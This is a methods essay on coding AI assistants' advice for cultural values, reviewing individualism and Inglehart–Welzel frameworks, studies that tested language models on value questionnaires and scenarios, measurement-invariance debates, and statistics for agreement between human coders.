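Students' choices in Triandis and Gelfand's 36 situations correlated modestly with the matching statements, but their correlations with statements that didn't match are more worrying.

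| Students' choices in the situations | Agreement with horizontal statements | Agreement with vertical statements |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualist | .11 | −.20 |
| Vertical individualist | .20 | .51 |
| Horizontal collectivist | .41 | .41 |
| Vertical collectivist | .07 | .29 |

The first two rows use the individualist statements and the last two the collectivist ones. Students who often chose horizontal collectivist answers agreed with vertical collectivist statements as much as with horizontal ones. Triandis and Gelfand acknowledge that the two collectivist types were hard to tell apart, especially in the statements, where they correlated at .50. If graduate students who knew the theory couldn't write answers that separated the two, coders will probably struggle to tell them apart in ordinary advice.

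Horizontal and vertical individualism seem to separate much better. Across the situations they correlated at −.50, which Triandis and Gelfand attribute to the difference between equality and hierarchy. But part of this negative correlation is arithmetic, because each student made 36 choices and every vertical individualist answer left one fewer for the other types. If the four scores had equal variance, their correlations would average −1/3 even if the students had chosen at random. When the same students rated statements and could agree with as many as they liked, the two types correlated at +.30.

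A codebook that allows one type per reply would create the same artificial opposition, which is another reason to allow several labels.

### One sentence and three kinds of individualism

Suppose the assistant had written: "Take the job, because in ten years you could be running the company."

Under the Hofstede rules, this is individualist because the woman's own career is the reason to act. A coder could also record high masculinity, since the sentence appeals to achievement. Under the Triandis rules, it is vertical individualism because the attraction is rising above other people. It probably gets no code on the Inglehart–Welzel self-expression axis, which has more to do with trust, political participation and freedom to choose one's life. Running a company may give the woman more freedom, but the sentence contains nothing about that.

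"It's your life" would count as individualist in all three. Two assistants could therefore look equally individualist on Hofstede's dimension even if one keeps telling people to be themselves and the other to get ahead. A study that reports "individualism" should say whether it coded the horizontal or vertical kind.

### Doubts about individualism as a measure

In 2002 the psychologists Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies, whose results were a problem for the field. It found that White Americans were more individualist and less collectivist than other groups overall. But they were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, the textbook examples of collectivists, and no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed greatly from White Americans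 on both measures.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers' questionnaires measured different things. When Triandis and Gelfand gave 90 students several scales, one scale of communal relationships correlated at .56 with horizontal collectivism but only .18 with vertical collectivism. None of the other researchers' scales measured vertical individualism. A country could easily rank high on one "collectivism" scale and low on another.

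Ulrich Schimmack, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener replied in 2005 that the problem was how people use rating scales. In some countries, respondents tend to agree with most statements regardless of content. Hofstede had corrected for such habits, but most of the studies in the meta-analysis hadn't. In an international student survey, Schimmack and his colleagues found that horizontal individualism matched Hofstede's country scores only after they made the correction. They concluded that the construct was sound but its measurement needed to be improved.

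Shinobu Kitayama went further and doubted that attitude questionnaires were the right tool, because much of a culture is in its practices and institutions, where individuals may not notice it.

Some researchers also think that how individualist people are depends partly on what they have just been thinking about. Experiments have "primed" people by getting them to think about themselves or their groups just before a test. *Does culture influence what and how we think?*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, found moderate effects on how people relate to others and how they think, and small effects on their values and self-descriptions. The effects were about as large as the differences between countries. Priming studies from that period have replicated poorly, so I wouldn't rely on the effect sizes. But the idea matters for AI advice, because a user who begins by mentioning her parents and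 the family shop may prime the assistant in much the same way. Researchers can test this by moving the mention of family to the end of the question or leaving it out.

The first reply is encouraging for coding. Coders don't ask an assistant how much it agrees with anything, so a habit of agreeing can't distort their labels, though a habit of writing at length can. Kitayama's objection supports working with text even more, because it is an argument for studying what a culture produces.

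### Advertisements and other cultural products

*Culture and Business* describes an early comparison of advertisements, which found that American ones tended to emphasise personal success, independence and individual benefit, while Korean ones emphasised harmony, family integrity and benefits to the group. Each audience also found its own country's kind of appeal more persuasive. These categories combine types of individualism that Triandis separates, since personal success is closer to the vertical kind and independence to the horizontal kind.

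Sharon Shavitt, Timothy Johnson and Jing Zhang later applied the horizontal–vertical distinction to 1,211 magazine advertisements from Denmark, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They looked for appeals to status, such as luxury, prestige or a celebrity's endorsement, and for appeals to pleasure. Status appeals were more prominent in the countries they classed as vertical, including the individualist United States and collectivist South Korea. Danish advertisements leaned more towards pleasure. Researchers comparing only individualism and collectivism would have missed this similarity between American and Korean advertisements.

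Their approach transfers well to advice because coders can recognise "mentions prestige" much more easily than "is vertical". They can label the concrete appeal, and the researcher can assign it to a type later. I would be more careful with pleasure, because the vertical individualists in Triandis and Gelfand's student sample valued it most (7.0 on the nine-point scale, against 6.6 for the horizontal ones). "You'll have fun there" therefore shouldn't count as evidence of a horizontal outlook.

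Morling and Lamoreaux's *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (2008) combined the results of many such studies of "cultural products", meaning tangible, public representations of a culture such as advertisements and popular texts. Products from Western countries, mostly the United States, were more individualist and less collectivist than products from countries such as Korea, Japan, China and Mexico. The differences were larger than those Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier had found in questionnaires.

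That is the best evidence that coding text for individualism can work, and it suggests that text may even show cultural differences more clearly than surveys do. But the comparison isn't like for like, because advertisers exaggerate, editors choose what to print, and the two meta-analyses covered different studies. An assistant's advice resembles these products in that a company shapes it for a large public, but unlike an advertisement, it also responds to one person's question.

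### The four types in language models

In *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, Tang, Zeng and Dong tested 11 models, including the long-superseded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all four types. The models answered the 32-item questionnaire by Singelis and colleagues, which has eight statements for each type, on a five-point scale. Tang, Zeng and Dong say in their introduction that they will also analyze text responses, but they report only questionnaire scores.

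Each model first completed the questionnaire ten times with no persona. A model that answered "neutral" to every item would score 24 out of a possible 40 on each type.

| Model | Horizontal individualism | Vertical individualism | Horizontal collectivism | Vertical collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 20 | 39 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
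| Moonshot-v1 | 31 | 27 | 28 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b | 23 | 17 | 16 | 20 |

Horizontal individualism scored highest, or tied for highest, in nine of the 11 models. Several models also agreed with nearly everything. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were above neutral on all four types, while Mistral-7b was below neutral on all four. Tang and colleagues treat the stability of each model's total score as evidence of stable traits, but the total adds individualism to collectivism, so it mostly measures how readily a model agrees. The correlation between two rounds of answers is more informative. It was 0.97 for GPT-4o and only 0.26 for Vicuna-7b, a small open model.

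Tang and colleagues then had each model answer as a person from one of eight countries. They conclude that most models score higher on horizontal individualism and lower on vertical collectivism when answering as Westerners, in line with human cultures. Their figures for Americans and Chinese support only the claim about vertical collectivism.

| Type | Models scoring higher as an American | Models scoring higher as a Chinese person | Ties |
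|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Vertical individualism | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Horizontal collectivism | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Vertical collectivism | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Centring each persona's scores, as researchers do with the PVQ, barely changes these results. Vertical collectivism is still higher for the Chinese persona in nine models, and horizontal individualism is higher for the American persona in six. The vertical individualism row is also odd, since Triandis uses the United States as an example of that type. The results still support coding all four types, because a single collectivism score would have combined vertical collectivism, the only type that consistently separated the two countries, with horizontal collectivism, which didn't.

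In *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, Luo, Du and Qiu told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being someone from one of 73 countries and regions and to write ten statements beginning "I am". Psychologists have long used this exercise, and people from collectivist countries tend to mention more roles and relationships. GPT-4 then coded each statement as social or not. Six research assistants also coded the statements GPT-4 had written, with three judging each one.

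The share of social statements fell as Hofstede's individualism score rose, with a correlation of −0.35 for GPT-3.5's statements and −0.37 for GPT-4's. Individualism therefore accounted for about an eighth of the variation between countries. The relationship was loose, and the two models gave opposite results for Japan. GPT-3.5's Japanese personas made social statements more often than its American ones (35% against 23%), while GPT-4's made them less often (25% against 36%).

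Luo and colleagues report a stronger correlation of −0.52 with human coders, and agreement of 0.74 between the human coders and GPT-4. Their published country scores don't support this. GPT-4's labels reproduce the reported −0.37, but the human labels correlate with individualism at only about −0.07. Belgium appears twice, with identical GPT-4 results but human scores of 0.55 and −0.56, so the table may have been mixed up during preparation. Until someone checks the original data, the GPT-4 figures are safer to cite.

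The social label is also much broader than collectivism. It applied to an Australian persona who liked having friends round for a barbecue and to a Swiss one who spoke several languages. Neither statement puts a group's interests first or concerns equality or rank. Coding advice this broadly would mean counting every mention of the woman's parents as collectivist.

None of these studies hand-coded free-form advice from AI models for all four types, and such a study may well not exist yet. A first one would benefit from using both dilemmas like the restaurant bill, where each type corresponds to a different answer, and ordinary questions like the one about the shop. The dilemmas would show which type a model favours when all four are available, and the ordinary questions would show how often its everyday advice contains enough evidence to identify a type.

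## Writing a codebook from the Inglehart–Welzel axes

The questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel axes have less to do with everyday advice than those behind the other three frameworks. Most of them concern religion, politics or sexual morality, so a coder could read hundreds of replies about jobs and parents without finding anything to label.

### From ten questions to two coordinates

The table gives shortened versions of the questions Tao and colleagues asked AI models. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) lists each question's axis.

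| Axis | Indicator | How respondents answer | Traditional or survival end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | 1 to 10 | Very important |
| | Qualities children should learn | Up to five from a list; independence and determination add a point each, obedience and religious faith subtract one | Obedience and faith |
| | Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Never justifiable |
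| | National pride | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all) | Very proud |
| | More respect for authority in future | Good thing, don't mind, bad thing | Good thing |
| Survival vs self-expression | Aims for the country | The two most important of four: order, fighting rising prices, more say in government, free speech | Order and prices |
| | Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all) | Unhappy |
| | Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Never justifiable |
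| | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Would never do |
| | Trust | Most people can be trusted, or one must be very careful | Be very careful |

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the cultural map from 393,536 survey responses collected between 2005 and 2022. They used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis:

1. They standardised each answer by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts a ten-point question and a four-point question in the same units.
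2. They found the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between respondents, then a second sum, uncorrelated with it, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.
3. They rotated this pair of sums so that, as far as possible, each question counts heavily towards one and very little towards the other. This is called varimax rotation.
4. They rescaled each respondent's two scores. Self-expression is 1.81 × the first score + 0.38, and secular-rational is 1.61 × the second score − 0.01.
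5. They averaged the results within each country and survey year, then across years.

Someone who scores 1 on the first component and 0 on the second therefore has coordinates of 2.19 for self-expression and −0.01 for secular-rational values. The two components capture 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so most of the differences between respondents don't appear on the map. People can also reach the same coordinate with different answers, because trusting other people can make up for never having signed a petition.

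Varimax keeps the two scores uncorrelated across respondents, but country averages can still correlate. In Dang and colleagues' survey data, the axes correlate at 0.47 across countries. A coder who often assigns both secular and self-expression codes to the same reply hasn't necessarily confused them.

Researchers calculate the coordinates in different ways. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with surveys of 40 countries. They split the ten indicators into thirteen components by counting four of the children's qualities separately, and gave every component on an axis equal weight. This let them score people and models the same way, but their coordinates aren't in the same units as Tao and colleagues'.

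Equal weights would be convenient for text codes too, but most of the codes would be missing. Daryani and colleagues kept a component for a country only if more than half of the respondents had answered it in every survey wave. By that standard, a researcher coding everyday advice would probably have to drop all thirteen components.

### Ten topics or a broader theory

One solution is a narrow codebook with codes only for the ten topics in the table. Even these need some adaptation, because several of the questions are about the respondent's own life. An assistant has no nationality to be proud of, and when it says "you'd be happier in the city", it isn't reporting its own happiness. A coder could still count "pray about it" as treating God as important, or "get your neighbours to sign a petition" as support for political action.

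A narrow codebook stays close to the survey but leaves most replies uncoded. The coded replies will mainly be answers to users who asked about abortion, coming out or bringing up children. An assistant's position on the map would then depend on a small and unusual part of its advice.

The alternative is a broad codebook, which covers the values that the axes are supposed to represent. Daryani and colleagues describe the traditional end as an emphasis on religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. They describe the other axis as a contrast between economic and physical security and such things as tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life. Much more advice touches on these. The two codebooks give very different results for the shop example:

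| Passage | Narrow codebook | Broad codebook |
|---|---|---|
| "It's your life" | None | Self-expression, for free choice |
| "you should take the job" | None | None |
| "Call your parents first, explain your reasons" | None | None, unless the coder reads the call as deference |
| "agree on how you will help them" | None | Traditional, for parent–child ties, or survival, for kinship obligations |
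| "If it isn't working after a year, you can go home" | None | None, though some coders would see a concern for security |

A coder could put the help for the parents on either axis, because the framework's own descriptions are inconsistent about family obligations. The codebook has to specify one, and researchers who choose different axes will put the same reply in different parts of the map.

The bigger problem is that a broad score can't be placed on the map, because a country's position comes only from the ten survey answers. If an assistant's advice looks more traditional than a country's score, the two may really differ, or the coder may have counted advice about parents while the survey researchers counted answers about God.

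As with appeals to prestige in advertisements, the safest approach is to code the concrete topic first, here with its direction ("family duty, supported" or "religion, opposed"), and apply the axes only during analysis. Readers can then see how much of a "traditional" score comes from topics the survey covers, which for the shop reply would be none of it.

### GYROval: 224 scenarios and twenty models

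Didenko and colleagues avoided blank codes by writing scenarios that raise the relevant values. They worked from Welzel's later revision of the axes, which runs from sacred to secular values and from obedient to emancipative ones. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, lists the twelve survey items behind the emancipative index, in four groups:

- autonomy: wanting children to learn independence and imagination, and not obedience
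- choice: accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- equality: rejecting the view that men have priority in education, jobs and political leadership
- voice: giving priority to free speech, a say in government, and a say at work and in the community

Some of these are easier to find in advice, since people do ask about divorce and about speaking up at work.

GYROval has eight topics of this kind, which Didenko and colleagues call facets. Four are the groups above, and the other four are agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance, on the sacred–secular axis. Didenko and colleagues crossed the facets with seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging somebody else's behaviour. This gives 8 × 7 × 4 = 224 scenarios, which Gemini 2.5 Flash generated and three experts screened.

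Each scenario offers two defensible options, one for each end of an axis. The shop dilemma could be an item in the advisory role, with "take the job" and "go home" as the options. A model's score is the share of its answers at the secular or emancipative end. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Two of the twenty, both associated with the Russian company Yandex, gave identical answers, so the sample was effectively nineteen models.

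Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W to test whether the models keep the same order under different conditions. W is 1 when every condition produces the same ranking, but its chance level depends on the number of conditions (0.25 for four roles, 0.5 for two languages). The table therefore gives the equivalent average rank correlation, whose chance level is always 0. The tests of language and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) used eleven models.

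| What changed | Effect on scores | Rank correlation, emancipative | Rank correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Average from 0.573 (agent) to 0.797 (judging others) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | Average from 0.549 (scientific) to 0.756 (family) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian | Average shift of 0.029 (emancipative) and 0.036 (secular) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | No significant shift | 0.97 | 0.99 |

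The average score varied by 0.224 between roles and by 0.207 between themes, more than 20% of the scale in both cases. Didenko and colleagues conclude that a score means little without knowing the mix of roles and themes that produced it, but that the ranking of the models is stable. All rank agreements were better than chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes.

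The middle of the ranking is less stable across roles, however. On the emancipative axis, the Russian model T-Lite ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another. On the secular axis, the average correlation between roles was only 0.35. A researcher can use GYROval to identify the most and least secular models, but not to rank two models near the middle.

The paired Russian version is the best-controlled part of the study because the models answered the same scenarios in both languages. Ten of the eleven models scored closer to the emancipative end in Russian, but the shifts were small, and none remained significant once Didenko and colleagues treated each scenario as one observation and corrected for the number of tests.

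The comparison between roles is weaker because each role had its own 56 scenarios, so some of the gap between advising (0.669) and judging (0.797) may come from the scenarios themselves. Option order is also a problem, because the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the poles, and the main test never reversed the order. In each role, the share of answers in which the models chose the second option is within 0.006 of the value score. A model that merely favoured second options would therefore look secular and emancipative. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of its size or of the models involved.

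They also did not give the scenarios to any human respondents, and they decline to place the models on the map of countries. A model's score is a share of choices, while a country's is a factor score, so the distance between them is meaningless.

### From answer probabilities to survey scores

Dang and colleagues placed their models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They kept the ten original indicators as "markers" and had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate scenarios about families, workplaces and the law, then selected 600 of them. In one scenario for the importance of God, a company is considering whether to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan.

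They tested three small open models (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families) on half of the scenarios and used the other half to develop ways of changing the models' values. Instead of reading a written answer, they read the scores, called logits, that a model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word. If z₁ is the logit for the secular or self-expression option and z₂ the logit for the other, then:

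P = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

P is the probability that the model chooses the secular or self-expression option when it has only two options. Dang and colleagues averaged P over the scenarios for each marker, then rescaled the average to fit the survey scale. On the ten-point abortion question, an average of 0.75 becomes 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75.

The result looks like a survey answer but means something different. A person who answers 7.75 on average thinks abortion is usually justifiable. A model with a P of 0.75 may hold a moderate position, or it may be nearly certain to choose the permissive option in three-quarters of the scenarios and the restrictive one in the rest. The scenario format also made all three models look more secular and more self-expressive than they did when answering the survey questions directly.

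Unlike Didenko and colleagues, Dang and colleagues tested their scenarios on people. They asked 65 Vietnamese respondents the ten survey questions and gave each of them 30 scenarios, three for each question. For six of the ten questions, respondents' survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the scenarios on at least one of two statistical tests.

| Marker | Correlation between survey answer and choices | Significant in at least one test |
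|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | Yes |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | Yes |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 | Yes |
| Children's qualities | 0.41 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.20 | No |
| Petitions | 0.13 | No |
| National pride | 0.12 | No |
| Abortion | 0.07 | Yes |
| Aims for the country | −0.11 | No |
| Trust | −0.30 | Yes |

Six may be too many. The negative correlation for trust suggests that more trusting people chose the trusting option less often, unless someone reversed a scale.

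Dang and colleagues' explanation for the failures is useful for anyone writing a broad codebook. Their happiness scenarios set happiness against duty, which is different from asking how happy someone is. Their scenarios for the country's aims were about individual life choices, as advice is, and people's choices in them had no clear relationship with their views on national priorities. The sample was small and came from one country, but the result is direct evidence that an everyday version of an indicator can measure something different from the original.

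### What a free-text version would need

Didenko and colleagues counted choices between two options, and Dang and colleagues read probabilities, so neither study involved coding written advice. To adapt either set of scenarios, a researcher would remove the options, ask the model for advice and code what it writes.

The scenarios would still be useful because they fix the topic, so the coder can record when a reply leaves out something obvious. An example is a reply that discusses only overtime pay, and not religion, when the scenario is about working on a religious holiday. Each reply would need the Schwartz codebook's entries (supported, opposed, mentioned or absent) for the scenario's topic, and a field for balanced responses.

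The study would also need advice written by people who have answered the survey questions. If people who say God is very important in their lives don't write advice that coders label as religious, there are no grounds for treating the code as a measure of that indicator. Every scenario should make the model the adviser, because GYROval's scores differed so much between roles. The results should stay as percentages of replies, because converting them to a ten-point scale would repeat the problem with Dang and colleagues' probabilities.

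### Do the questions mean the same in every country?

All of this takes the country scores for granted, but political scientists disagree about whether they are comparable. The technical term is measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The usual model for one question is:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

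The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* distinguishes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same questions to measure the same value in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given increase in the value raises the answers by the same amount in every country. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average. Researchers normally want all three before they compare national averages.

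In 2016, Alemán and Woods tested both the original axes and Welzel's revision. They concluded that the scores are mostly not comparable, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Sokolov points out that they covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them with one country each. He tested the emancipative index in all ten and found that it failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one of the twelve items had a weak, insignificant or negative loading. Only the "choice" group of items passed, under a method that tolerates small differences between countries.

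Sokolov also shows how averages can mislead. If two countries have the same true average of 3.5 on a four-point scale, but people in one prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the measured averages could approach 4 and 3. Where he could check, the distortion was modest. Correcting the "choice" scores weakened their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country only from −0.50 to −0.44. But he couldn't make that correction for the other three groups of questions, which have bigger problems.

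Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods that their indices describe societies and that weak correlations between individuals' answers don't invalidate them. They regard the indices as formative, meaning that the items define the construct, much as subjects define an overall exam mark. In a reflective measure, the items are symptoms of one underlying value and should rise and fall together. Welzel and Inglehart argue that a formative index should be judged by how well it predicts other things, and that theirs explain 60 to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries in areas such as economic development. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, similarly complains that scholars who insist on internal coherence discard constructs that are strongly linked to other variables.

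Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) then challenged the test itself in *Non-invariance*, denying that non-invariance proves that people understand the questions differently. They argue that a main cause is arithmetic, because the scales have fixed ends and national averages differ. In an invented example, 40% of people in one country accept abortion and 60% accept divorce, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The two answers correlate at 0.67. In another country the figures are 2% and 20%, and again everyone who accepts abortion accepts divorce. The correlation there is only 0.29, although people in both countries understand the questions in the same way.

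*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) objects that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for calling the values formative. Welzel's side answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof of the scale effect. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that non-invariance can arise even when people understand the questions the same way, not that they actually do.

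On the formative view, the items define the index, so a coder who replaces God and abortion with parents and careers is measuring a different index, and only the narrow codebook is legitimate. On the reflective view, the items are symptoms of an underlying value, so other symptoms could take their place and a broad codebook is legitimate in principle. But the researcher then has to show that the new codes correlate with one another, and that they do so in replies to users from different countries. Sokolov argues that Welzel and Inglehart in practice treat the items as symptoms, because their use of the index implies that researchers could estimate a missing group of items from the others.

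A coder also can't simply borrow Welzel's defence, because it depends on decades of evidence linking survey scores to development and institutions, and coded advice has no such record. His point about arithmetic does apply, because the codes have a fixed scale even though free text doesn't. If religion appears in 2% of replies and family duty in 20%, the two codes can't correlate above 0.29, however closely they are related. Weak correlations involving rare codes are therefore not enough reason to reject a codebook.

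Divorce is probably the best topic to start with. It belongs to "choice", the one group of items that passed Sokolov's test, and people often ask for advice about their marriages. But the codebook would need to exclude advice that depends on the circumstances, such as telling a friend to leave a violent husband.

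## Measuring agreement between coders

Coders using any of the four codebooks have to make judgement calls, such as whether "agree on how you will help them" expresses affection or duty. Before relying on the labels, a researcher needs to know how often a second coder, working alone from the same rules, would choose the same ones.

Published studies often give readers too little information to interpret agreement between coders. In *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 956 articles from four leading psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended material. Of these, 79% reported an agreement statistic, but only 36% provided a coding manual and 23% provided one with enough detail. Readers who see a kappa without the manual can't tell what the coders agreed about.

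### From training to final labels

Coders who label whole replies all use the same units, but those who label the reasons within them may divide the same reply differently. Conry-Murray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring agreement on the units separately from agreement on the labels.

The coders then study the codebook, label some practice replies and discuss every difference. This usually exposes gaps in the rules, so the researcher revises the codebook and runs a pilot, in which the coders label a fresh batch without talking to each other. Several rounds may be necessary. The practice replies can't count towards the final agreement figure, because the coders have already discussed them. The researcher also can't choose a practice round as the final test after seeing that agreement was unusually high.

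To test agreement, two coders independently label the same random sample, typically 10% to 30% of the material. The sample should cover many different dilemmas, because coders who have decided how to label one reply about the family shop will find the next ten easy.

The coders shouldn't know which model wrote a reply or which country the user came from. A coder who expects advice for Koreans to be collectivist may see a duty in a sentence that she would pass over in advice for Americans. Researchers can shuffle the replies, remove the names of models and countries, and standardise the formatting, since some models use far more headings and bullet points than others. Language is harder to hide because translating the replies can change their tone. Coders do need to see the user's question so they can tell, for example, whether the user or the assistant first mentioned the user's parents.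 Afterwards, the researcher can ask the coders to guess each reply's model and country, and if they do much better than chance, the blinding failed.

The coders should settle their differences only after calculating agreement. They can discuss each case, ask a third coder to decide or defer to an expert. Discussion is the most informative method, but the more senior or stubborn coder may win. The researcher should keep the original labels whichever method she chooses. Usually only one person codes each remaining reply, and coders' habits can drift apart over weeks of work, so it helps to include an occasional reply that both label.

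The study should report agreement separately for each code, since a codebook can work well for "money" and badly for "conformity". A single overall figure is also easy to inflate. In simulations by Conry-Murray and colleagues, two mediocre coders had a kappa of 0.37. When a quarter of the material consisted of trivially easy matches, such as missing answers, their kappa rose to 0.55. In a study of AI advice, empty replies and outright refusals could inflate kappa in the same way.

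Choosing which coders to report has a similar effect. In another simulation, six mediocre coders had a Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two coders) of 0.64, but 52% of the time at least one pair reached 0.70. A researcher who reported only that pair would make the coding look better than it was. Conry-Murray and colleagues call such practices "kappa-hacking" and recommend reporting every test round.

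### Kappa and alpha for a rare code

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of replies to which both coders give the same label. But two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as she actually did.

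Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

With two coders and a yes-or-no code, Dₒ is the share of replies they label differently. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both coders' pooled labels would differ. If the pool has n₁ yes labels and n₀ no labels, N in total, then Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ / (N(N − 1)). Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and rating scales, where a larger gap between ratings counts as a larger disagreement.

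Suppose two coders judge 100 replies for "collectivist reason present". Both say yes to 4 replies and no to 88, and each says yes to another 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92 replies, so pₒ is 0.92. Each coder says yes to 8 replies in all. By chance, they would both say yes with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 and both say no with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464, so pₑ is the sum, 0.8528.

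κ = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.46

Their 200 labels include 16 yeses and 184 noes, so Dₑ is 2 × 16 × 184 / (200 × 199) = 0.148.

α = 1 − 0.08 / 0.148 = 0.46

Now suppose the code is common, so that both coders say yes to 46 replies and no to 46, and they again split on 8. Raw agreement is still 0.92, but kappa is 0.84. Coders who each said yes to half the replies would differ on about 50 by chance, far more than the 8 here. With the rare code, where each coder said yes to only 8 replies, they would differ on about 15 by chance, so 8 disagreements is still about half the chance level.

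Some researchers consider this unfair to rare codes and prefer Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but its expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. In the first example, expected agreement is only 0.147, and AC1 is 0.91. The table also includes a third case, in which the second coder never uses the code.

| Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Agreement on "yes" |
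|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

AC1 is as high in the third case as in the first, although in the third the coders never agree that a reply contains a collectivist reason. AC1 mostly reflects how often they agree that a reply doesn't contain one. The last column is twice the number of replies both coders marked yes, divided by that doubled number plus the number of replies on which they disagreed. In the first case it is 8/16, so when one coder says yes, the other does too only half the time.

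A low kappa for a rare code is usually warranted, because many of the coders' yes labels are wrong. Suppose two coders each label 90% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently, so that they agree on 82%. If 500 of 1,000 replies contain a collectivist reason, each coder marks 450 of them correctly and 50 other replies by mistake, so 10% of each coder's yes labels are wrong. If only 100 replies contain one, each coder marks 90 correctly and another 90 by mistake, so half of the yes labels are wrong, and kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.39. Simulations by Conry-Murray and colleagues produced a similar drop, from 0.67 to 0.42, with raw agreement steady at about 82%. They suggest reporting percentage agreement alongside kappa for rare codes, which is sensible as long as it doesn't replace kappa.

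For a rare code, a study should give all four counts, kappa or alpha with a confidence interval, and the agreement on "yes". The interval can be very wide. In the first example, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.77, which ranges from little better than chance to good agreement. If both coders had said yes to one of the replies they split on, kappa would have been 0.55. So double-coding 10% of 1,000 replies is too little for a code this rare. The researcher can double-code more replies, or add some that are likely to contain the code, but kappa will probably be higher in the enriched sample than in ordinary replies, so she should report the enriched sample's kappa separately.

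No cut-off for kappa suits every study. Many researchers want at least 0.70, and Krippendorff recommended 0.80 for his alpha. Conry-Murray and colleagues advise choosing the threshold before the test and setting it higher where bad coding could do harm. They give "over 90% agreement twice in a row" as an example rule for ending practice, but all three pairs in the table would meet a 90% standard.

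How much error a study can tolerate also depends on the comparison. Suppose one model gives collectivist reasons in 10% of its replies and another in 30%. Coders who are right 90% of the time would find them in 18% and 34%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 16, or 0.8 of its true size. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) mentions the classic remedy of dividing the measured effect by the shrinkage. Here, 16 / 0.8 gives the true 20. But this works only if the coders are equally accurate for both models. If coders make more false positives on longer replies, the errors could create a difference between a wordy model and a terse one.

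### Scores that correlate but never match

When replies are rated on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between the coders' ratings as evidence of agreement. In this invented example, two coders rate how collectivist five replies are, from 1 to 7.

| Coder | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

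The correlation is 1, even though the coders never give the same reply the same score. A correlation depends only on whether the scores rise and fall together, so a constant gap between the coders doesn't affect it. The gap does lower the version of alpha for rating scales. The coders' scores for each reply differ by 1 point, a squared difference of 1, and the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores is 5, so alpha is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If the first coder's scores ran from 1 to 5 and the second's from 3 to 7, the correlation would still be 1, but alpha would be 0.40.

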